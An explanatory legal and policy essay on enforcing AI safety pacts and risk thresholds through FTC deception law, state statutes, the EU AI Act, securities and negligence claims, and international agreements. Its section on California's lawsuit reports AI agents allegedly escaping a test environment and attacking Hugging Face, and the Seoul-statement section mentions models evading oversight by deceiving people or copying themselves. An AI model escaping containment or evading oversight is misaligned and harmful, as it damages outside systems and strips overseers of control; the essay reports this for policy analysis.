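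1. What limit applies on the day after the talks fail? "The parties will continue discussions" means that none does.
2. Could two honest testers run the test and reach the same yes or no? Look for the token budget, the number of tries and the consequence as well as the score.
3. Who can start the process? If only the developer can, expect silence.
4. Who decides if the parties don't, and who replaces that person?
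5. Does each outside rule have a date, or the words "as amended"? If it can change, find out who can change it.
6. What must a developer stop doing while the question is open, and does that include internal use?
7. Who sees the test results and training logs, and who pays them?
8. Who would want to sue, and could they get an order before a training run ends?
9. How quickly can a signatory leave, and can it leave while it is in breach?

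## How regulators can enforce pacts that signatories cannot

Most of the AI pacts of 2026 are not contracts, so their signatories can't sue one another over them. A regulator may still be able to act, because a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have also begun to turn developers' self-chosen thresholds into legal duties. Shareholders and accident victims can also use a pact against the company that signed it.

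### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in US commerce. The FTC (1983) told Congress that a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to show that the company actually misled anyone. It presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. It generally ignores obvious exaggeration, honest opinion and outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

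A promise can be deceptive even if the company made it voluntarily. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a law firm's post about the Biden administration's AI pledges, points out that the FTC has sued many companies for falsely claiming to follow voluntary rules on European customers' data.

The FTC also used an industry code against Google in 2012. Google had told Safari users that the browser's default settings would block a certain advertising cookie, then placed advertising cookies anyway. The FTC noted that Google had also advertised its membership of the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members must disclose how they collect data. The FTC explained that Google paid $22.5 million only because it had violated an order from October 2011.

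The FTC usually responds to a first deception with an order to stop, which the company often accepts in a settlement. A company that breaks a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, according to the FTC (2025), and the maximum was just over $53,000 in 2025. An order can still change how a company works. Google's 2011 order required it to run a privacy programme and submit to independent audits for 20 years. A similar order could require outside audits of an AI lab that had misdescribed its safety testing.

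### A threshold that does not exist yet

Under the White House milestones, each signatory of the Accord is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. If a company without an auditor tells customers in January 2027 that it has one, the FTC has an easy case. If the company only misses the deadline, the FTC can easily prove that, but it would also want evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise or that it let customers go on believing the promise.

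The FTC could hardly show that a company's claim to have "minimum internal standards" was false, because the milestones don't specify what those standards must contain.

Deception law has one advantage over contract law, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer. Suppose lab A's website says it belongs to a pact that bars training dangerous models without an outside audit. A reasonable customer would assume that the labs have decided what counts as dangerous. Under version 1 of their clause they haven't, so the claim is misleading from the day it appears. The FTC would only have to prove that the labs had set no threshold, whereas labs B and C lose in contract because nobody can say what the threshold should have been.

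Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, has argued that the agency could enforce the White House Accord as a public promise. The Accord's wording limits this approach. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and names no auditors or consequences. A company that says it "should" have an auditor has not clearly said that it has one. But the signatories also declared that they were committed to the steps, and whether a company has an auditor or a board committee is a matter of fact. Chilson's argument is therefore strongest for those steps and weakest for the "standards and best practices" that the companies have yet to write. It is also stronger against a company that repeated the promise in its marketing than against one that only signed at the White House.

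The FTC was already investigating when the companies signed. On 30 September, the day after the ceremony, it confirmed an inquiry into the dangers that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies may pose to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). These demands can require written answers as well as existing documents.

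The FTC asked for marketing materials along with records of safeguards and security incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That combination suggests a deception inquiry, in which investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. The agency also planned to question METR, which had audited several of the incidents, according to AI Central. An auditor under a safety pact should therefore expect regulators to ask for its files.

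Engadget also notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which set the December dates with the companies. He will know exactly what they promised, but he may be reluctant to accuse the administration's partners of deception.

State attorneys general can also act, because every state has a law against deceptive business practices. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, and four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. Tokenfeed, a small news site, says the complaint accuses OpenAI of spending 1% to 2% of its computing power on safety after promising 20%. If so, a court can compare OpenAI's records with the promised figure, which it couldn't do if the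 company had only promised to choose a figure later.

### Statutes that bind developers to their own thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires safety frameworks from developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, so the threshold it chooses becomes a legal duty, but the state has no power to set a stricter one. The developer can loosen its threshold without permission, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

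New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature amended it in 2026, takes the same approach as California's law. The amendments dropped a rule that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York adds a supervisory office inside its financial regulator and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

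Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", whether or not they have promised to. They can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories of the chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, and hold back any model whose risks are unacceptable. The developer proposes the tiers, but because the duty to mitigate comes from the Act, the European Commission can object that a tier is too lenient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

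| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer, subject to challenge by the Commission |
| If there is no threshold | The framework is incomplete, which is a violation | The same | A breach of the code, and probably of the Act |
| If the developer loosens it | It publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Broadly the same | It sends the new framework and its reasons to the EU's AI Office |
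| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcement so far | A watchdog's allegation against OpenAI | Too early | The power to fine is four months old |

Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's framework (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level. California officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune reported. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the state's SB 53, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer that writes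 its own rules can therefore also benefit from writing them unclearly.

Labs A, B and C could use these statutes by each promising to copy the agreed threshold into its published framework. California's attorney general could then penalise lab A for ignoring the threshold, even if a judge ruled that the pact was not a contract.

A $1 million fine would be only 0.5% of the $200 million that lab C gained by refusing to negotiate in the earlier invented example. Under the EU Act, a developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe $600 million. The expected fine would exceed lab C's gain if the chance of a full fine were above one in three.

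OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such an exemption could have let developers comply by signing a pact, even if they didn't keep it. SB 53 contains no general exemption of this kind.

Federal policy may conflict with the state laws. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy in July 2026 under which intending to comply with state law is no defence to deception. The proposal concerns companies that alter a model's answers without telling users, so it shouldn't affect a rule about when to stop training. Arnold & Porter warns that the FTC's theory is untested and makes it harder to reconcile state duties, federal duties and a company's own commitments.

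### What companies tell investors

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor who sues has to prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused a loss. The Accord's signatories include Google, Meta and Nvidia, which have listed shares or a listed parent.

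In *Macquarie v Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break SEC Rule 10b-5(b), but that a half-truth can. A developer that never mentions a pact to investors therefore does not break the rule, but it could if it tells them it "operates under agreed safety thresholds" when the signatories have agreed none.

Promises about the future get more protection under a 1995 statute. A listed company is generally not liable to private investors for a forecast that carries meaningful warnings, such as "we expect to agree a common threshold by June, but talks may fail". The protection doesn't extend to a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, a company making such a sale is also liable for a material misstatement in its registration document, even if it honestly believed what it wrote. The Next Web reported in June that OpenAI was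 weeks away from an expected filing to go public, so a carelessly worded sentence about safety pacts could soon cost it more than it would cost Google.

Regulators have brought securities cases over safety claims before. In 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023. The Commission could cite recognised engineering standards that the dam had failed to meet. Until AI has such standards, investors will mostly have to base their cases on false statements of simple fact, such as a claim that an audit took place.

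### Reasonable care after an accident

Someone harmed by a developer can sue for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care when the developer owed them a duty of care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through such claims, because US courts consider what was reasonable, not just what was common. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio lost its cargo. Many tugs had no radio, but the court found the tug's owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo.

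The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant who skips a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. In the earlier invented example, a delay costs lab A $25 million a week and an unaudited model adds a 1% chance of a $20 billion attack. A 30-day audit therefore costs about $107 million, and the expected harm is $200 million. Skipping the audit is careless if it would have prevented more than about 54% of that expected harm.

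The Hand formula for negligence applies without a pact, but a pact helps the victim by showing that lab A foresaw the danger and thought an audit was practical. A pact that defers the threshold is weaker evidence, because it shows that lab A knew it should stop somewhere but not that it had accepted a particular point. Lab A would argue that no lab had settled on a number, and the victim would cite the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

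Other obstacles have little to do with the pact. The victim has to show that an audit would have caught the problem. American and English courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and most losses from hacking are purely financial.

A related claim, negligent undertaking, depends more directly on what the company set out to do. Someone who takes on a task to protect others and does it carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increased the danger, or if people were harmed because somebody relied on the work. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside ordinary negligence. Negligent undertaking fits a lab that ran a promised audit badly much better than a lab that never started one.

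### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when hundreds of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, are unfair competition and public nuisance, which is harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state did not plead negligence, but a court will have to consider much of the same evidence, including whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

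In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while breaking its internal policies and missing signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than published material.

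OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In a negligence case, that would be the tug owner's argument. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. It had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

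The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. California courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can grow quickly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

An injunction would matter more, because the judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Labs B and C could hardly get such an order against lab A under a vague pact. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

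California also has a more direct promise from OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with it that included safety commitments, such as a committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta could insist on binding terms because OpenAI needed his clearance, and governments rarely have that much leverage when they invite companies to a summit.

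### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

Deception law and securities law mostly punish companies for what they have said. A lawyer who reads the California complaint may therefore advise a developer to describe its safeguards less fully, change "will" to "should" and stay out of the next pact. The Accord's wording is consistent with this kind of caution, although the companies may simply have wanted an easy deal.

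Privacy law suggests that companies respond to enforcement more by becoming vague than by falling silent. The FTC has policed privacy policies for more than 20 years, and companies still publish them, partly because some laws require it. But a law firm's 2023 post describes them as "famous for being opaque and/or overly complex". It adds that the FTC has nonetheless brought hundreds of cases over them, most of which ended in settlements. If AI frameworks also become vaguer, outsiders will learn less from them about when a developer would stop.

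American evidence law generally bars accident victims from using a company's later repair of a machine to prove negligence, because the company might otherwise leave the machine unrepaired. Legislators could give similar protection to a developer that voluntarily adopts a strict threshold and narrowly misses it, while keeping the developer liable for lying about the result.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a larger reward, modelled on a 1957 US statute that caps nuclear operators' liability for accidents. A federal body would certify developers that document their safety work thoroughly, and certified developers would get a liability cap. This would make promises more attractive to developers, but victims of a very large accident would bear the losses above the cap unless the government paid.

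Duties that apply regardless of what a company has said work better against companies that make no promises. The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company promised nothing, as long as the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Article 55 of the EU AI Act likewise binds Meta, even though Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. To discourage vague thresholds, a law must also specify how precise they have to be. SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach, whereas the EU code requires measurable tiers, so a signatory that writes a vague tier breaks the code.

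## How promises between governments to set thresholds bind them

California and the EU can regulate only developers that do business there, so a threshold covering every frontier developer would need an agreement between governments. Governments have already promised one another to work on such thresholds later. Under international law, states can bind themselves to negotiate, though English judges mostly refuse to accept that companies can. There must be good evidence that the states meant to bind themselves.

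### Treaties and political declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong and owes the other parties reparation. A political declaration only records what governments intend, so a government that ignores it may lose trust but does not break the law.

Whether a document binds governments doesn't depend on its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted.

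A promise can set precise numbers without being legally binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile at 300 kg, but the US government regarded these as political commitments. President Trump withdrew the US from the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran sued over the renewed sanctions, but it had to rely on a 1955 friendship treaty rather than the deal itself. Governments could similarly declare an exact limit on an AI model's hacking score and remain legally free to ignore it.

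### A duty to negotiate and a duty to conclude

Polish troops seized Vilna, now Vilnius, in 1920. Lithuania kept its border with Poland closed, and a stretch of railway across it fell out of use. In 1927 both governments accepted a resolution of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which recommended direct talks to restore good relations. The talks did not reopen the line. Poland argued that because Lithuania had agreed to negotiate, it was obliged to make the agreements that would restore traffic. The Council asked the world court of the time for its opinion.

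The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931) held that Lithuania had to enter talks and pursue them as far as possible with a view to an agreement. But "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement", so Lithuania could keep the railway line closed if honest talks failed. Poland also argued that members of the League of Nations had promised in its founding treaty to secure freedom of communications, but the court found that this general promise did not oblige anyone to open a particular railway. The decision was unanimous, so the Polish judge voted against Poland, as The Spectator's *Equal Justice* (1931) pointed out.

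The ICJ found a stronger duty in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges could not answer fully, and turned to disarmament as the way to end the uncertainty. Under article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The court held that this is a duty to achieve a precise result, disarmament, through good-faith negotiation, and not only a duty to behave in a certain way. All fourteen judges agreed that states must bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

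Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies the result the talks must produce, whereas the League's resolution mentioned only good relations. Most countries also gave up the right to nuclear weapons partly in return for this promise. Governments that wanted a comparable duty for AI would have to state what the threshold must achieve and promise to finish the talks, not just hold them.

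Even this stronger duty has proved almost impossible to enforce. The 1996 opinion was only advisory. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, filed claims against nine nuclear-armed states. Only the UK, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. About 12,000 warheads remain, and no court has ruled on whether any nuclear power has broken article VI.

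### Bolivia's century of talks

Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and accepted the loss in a peace treaty in 1904. Over the next century, Chile repeatedly said it was willing to discuss giving Bolivia access to the sea. Bolivia sued in 2013, arguing that these statements had created a duty to negotiate, and lost by twelve votes to three.

The International Court of Justice held in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) that states are free to start and stop talks but can agree to be bound to negotiate. For such an obligation to exist, the words they used, the subject and the conditions of the talks must show that they intended to be bound. A history of negotiating is not enough.

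None of Bolivia's documents passed, as the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018) explains:

- The minutes of a 1920 meeting recorded the Bolivian minister's own statement that they created no rights or obligations.
- In 1975 the two presidents committed themselves to "continue the dialogue" on problems such as Bolivia's lack of a coast, but did not mention sovereign access to the sea.
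- A 13-point agenda of 2006 listed the "maritime issue" without any promise about it.
- Chile's separate statements expressed willingness, for instance to "give an ear" to Bolivian proposals, and did not undertake anything.

A government can bind itself by a public statement alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had intended to commit itself. In 2018 the court found no such intention in Chile's statements about negotiating Bolivia's access to the Pacific. Bolivia also argued that it had relied on those statements, but could not show that it had changed its position to its detriment. Finally, it argued that all this material together created a duty even if no single item did. The court held that promises with no legal force do not become binding when combined.

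Judge Robinson, dissenting, thought two of the exchanges were treaties. He pointed to a 1961 Chilean memorandum and Bolivia's reply, in which the two sides agreed on direct negotiations, their purpose and the kind of compensation Chile would receive. In his view, an expression of willingness can bind if the context shows that the parties meant it to. A government that wants to avoid arguments like his can state in its AI declaration that the declaration creates no legal obligations.

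When a state has a duty to negotiate, the talks must be meaningful, so neither side may insist on its own position without considering any change. Each side must also pay reasonable regard to the other's interests. A state that named one figure and refused to consider any other would therefore be in breach, whereas in a private dispute lab A could probably hold out honestly for a 50% threshold until the talks ended.

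The ICJ can apply these rules only to states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Bolivia could sue Chile because both had joined a 1948 Latin American treaty on settling disputes. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has not given one. A treaty on AI thresholds would therefore need its own clause saying who decides disputes.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

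Governments have solved the problem of agreeing thresholds later at least once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and aerosols. The negotiators expected the science to improve, so they set limits at once and included a procedure for changing them.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year, and expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. Under article 2(9), the parties can then "adjust" the limits on any chemical the Protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, including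 those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

Suppose 150 countries vote, of which 110 are developing countries. An adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing countries and 21 from the other 40. If 80 developing countries and 20 others voted for it, it would fail despite having 100 votes.

The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the middle of 1998. A 1990 adjustment required a complete phase-out by 2000. In November 1992 the parties agreed to a 75% cut from 1994 and a complete end from 1996, apart from essential uses. That adjustment came into force in September 1993. In six years, the parties had turned a promise to halve production and use into a near-total ban without negotiating a new treaty.

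The parties to the Montreal Protocol have made every adjustment by consensus, never by vote. The option to vote may still have influenced the talks, because a country that knows it can be outvoted gains less by holding out. Holdouts do not face that pressure under the whaling treaty. Three-quarters of its voting members can set new catch limits, but any member can exempt itself by objecting in time. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and later resumed hunting.

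The parties can use the adjustment power only for chemicals already on the Montreal Protocol's list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1992 meeting that brought forward the CFC deadline also adopted an amendment covering other chemicals, and the last party ratified it only in 2014. Governments should make both the test and the pass mark adjustable by vote in an AI treaty, because AI tests go out of date within months and a treaty that allowed votes only on the pass mark would soon be left with an outdated test.

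Ozone was also an easier subject in other ways. A small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes were being developed, and a tonne of CFCs is the same in every country. No government thought that its security depended on having more CFCs than its rivals.

### The Seoul ministers' thresholds

In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed a statement in Seoul, the day after companies there made their own safety commitments. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". China attended but did not sign.

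The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is worded more weakly than the announcement. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards. They have "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. These phrases are much like Chile's willingness to listen, so the ICJ would almost certainly find that they create no duty to negotiate.

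The ministers agreed that the thresholds should catch models that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. These descriptions are too loose for a court to apply, but they would give later negotiators a criterion to start from.

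The French summit ended without shared thresholds. About 60 countries signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it set no limits, and the UK and the United States did not sign it.

Governments continued to cooperate on testing. Nine countries and the EU had formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and a year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, the members wanted to focus on the science of measuring AI. The network shares good practice but does not set limits, and China is not a member.

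The Paris Declaration of November 2026 again promised a common framework, but Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models (Libnanews, 2026). In October, the UK and Canada had agreed to identify "priority areas for future cooperation" on common security standards (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, 2026). The two countries have therefore not yet chosen the subjects they will later try to agree on.

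### Britain's Manchester Compact

This month the UK takes over from the United States as president of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He now calls the planned agreement the Manchester Compact, after the city where leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027.

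10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for AI. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. None of these is a threshold, although a government could check whether a developer had reported an incident or given an expert access. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before this month's G20 meeting in Florida, and those standards may be more specific.

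The G20 has no founding treaty and works by consensus, so a leaders' declaration would be political and any member could block it. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that in September all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding US text that recommends separate rules for each sector and no new AI regulators. Few people know what form the compact will take, and it needs the support of both the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises Politico's reporting. According to the same article, Britain will probably avoid any major step this month and begin private talks instead.

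The best precedent for the British plan is in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a committee of bank supervisors raised the minimum for a bank's highest-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. G20 leaders endorsed the figure in 2010. Neither the committee nor the G20 could legally impose it, but countries wrote it into their own laws. If AISI and its partners proposed a number for AI, the G20 could endorse that too. But every large economy already had a bank regulator to apply the capital rule, and the Carolina Principles discourage governments from creating an equivalent for AI.

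British officials are also considering a "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A smaller group could agree stricter terms and even sign a treaty. Without the United States and China, though, it could regulate nearly all of the companies that train the strongest models only through rules on what they sell in member countries.

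Delay can also hold up domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, so if the talks in Manchester fail, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a law. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

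### Two proposed treaties

Researchers have drafted stricter agreements than any government has offered. Most start from training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it because the training requires thousands of specialised chips.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. If a model exceeded a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and its developer's security and management. An international network of safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The threshold would only determine which models the institutes examine, and they would decide whether to stop development based on their judgement of each model.

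This design resembles the three labs' expert clause, and has the same weakness if the experts have no criterion. Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing is immature, and quote AISI's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to prove that their models are safe. The choice acts as a default when the evidence is unclear, since the developer carries on under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

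Earlier proposals put the compute threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Their proponents agree that the threshold must change, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments meet at least once a year to review it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months.

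The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and setting them too high could be disastrous. The ban would cover models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

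Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would be in charge and the thresholds could change after the agreement came into force. They want few parties involved in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But if both countries must consent, either could block a tighter limit. The old limit would then stay in force, which would still be better than the labs' promise alone, but it would become less effective over time.

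Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10^24 limit after sixteen months. Scher and colleagues propose slowing this progress by also banning research that makes training more efficient, but compliance with such a ban is much harder to verify than the use of chips.

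Governments could adopt the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, but the United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a technology they consider vital to their security. The 1987 version of the rule was more favourable to large users because it required approval from two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An AI version could count computing power instead, which would give the United States a veto for now because it has most of the world's AI chips.

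The treaty could tighten the limit automatically, for example by halving the compute threshold every eight months unless the parties voted to keep it. A country that wanted to weaken the limit would then have to persuade the others, and a deadlock would no longer help the country with the strongest models.
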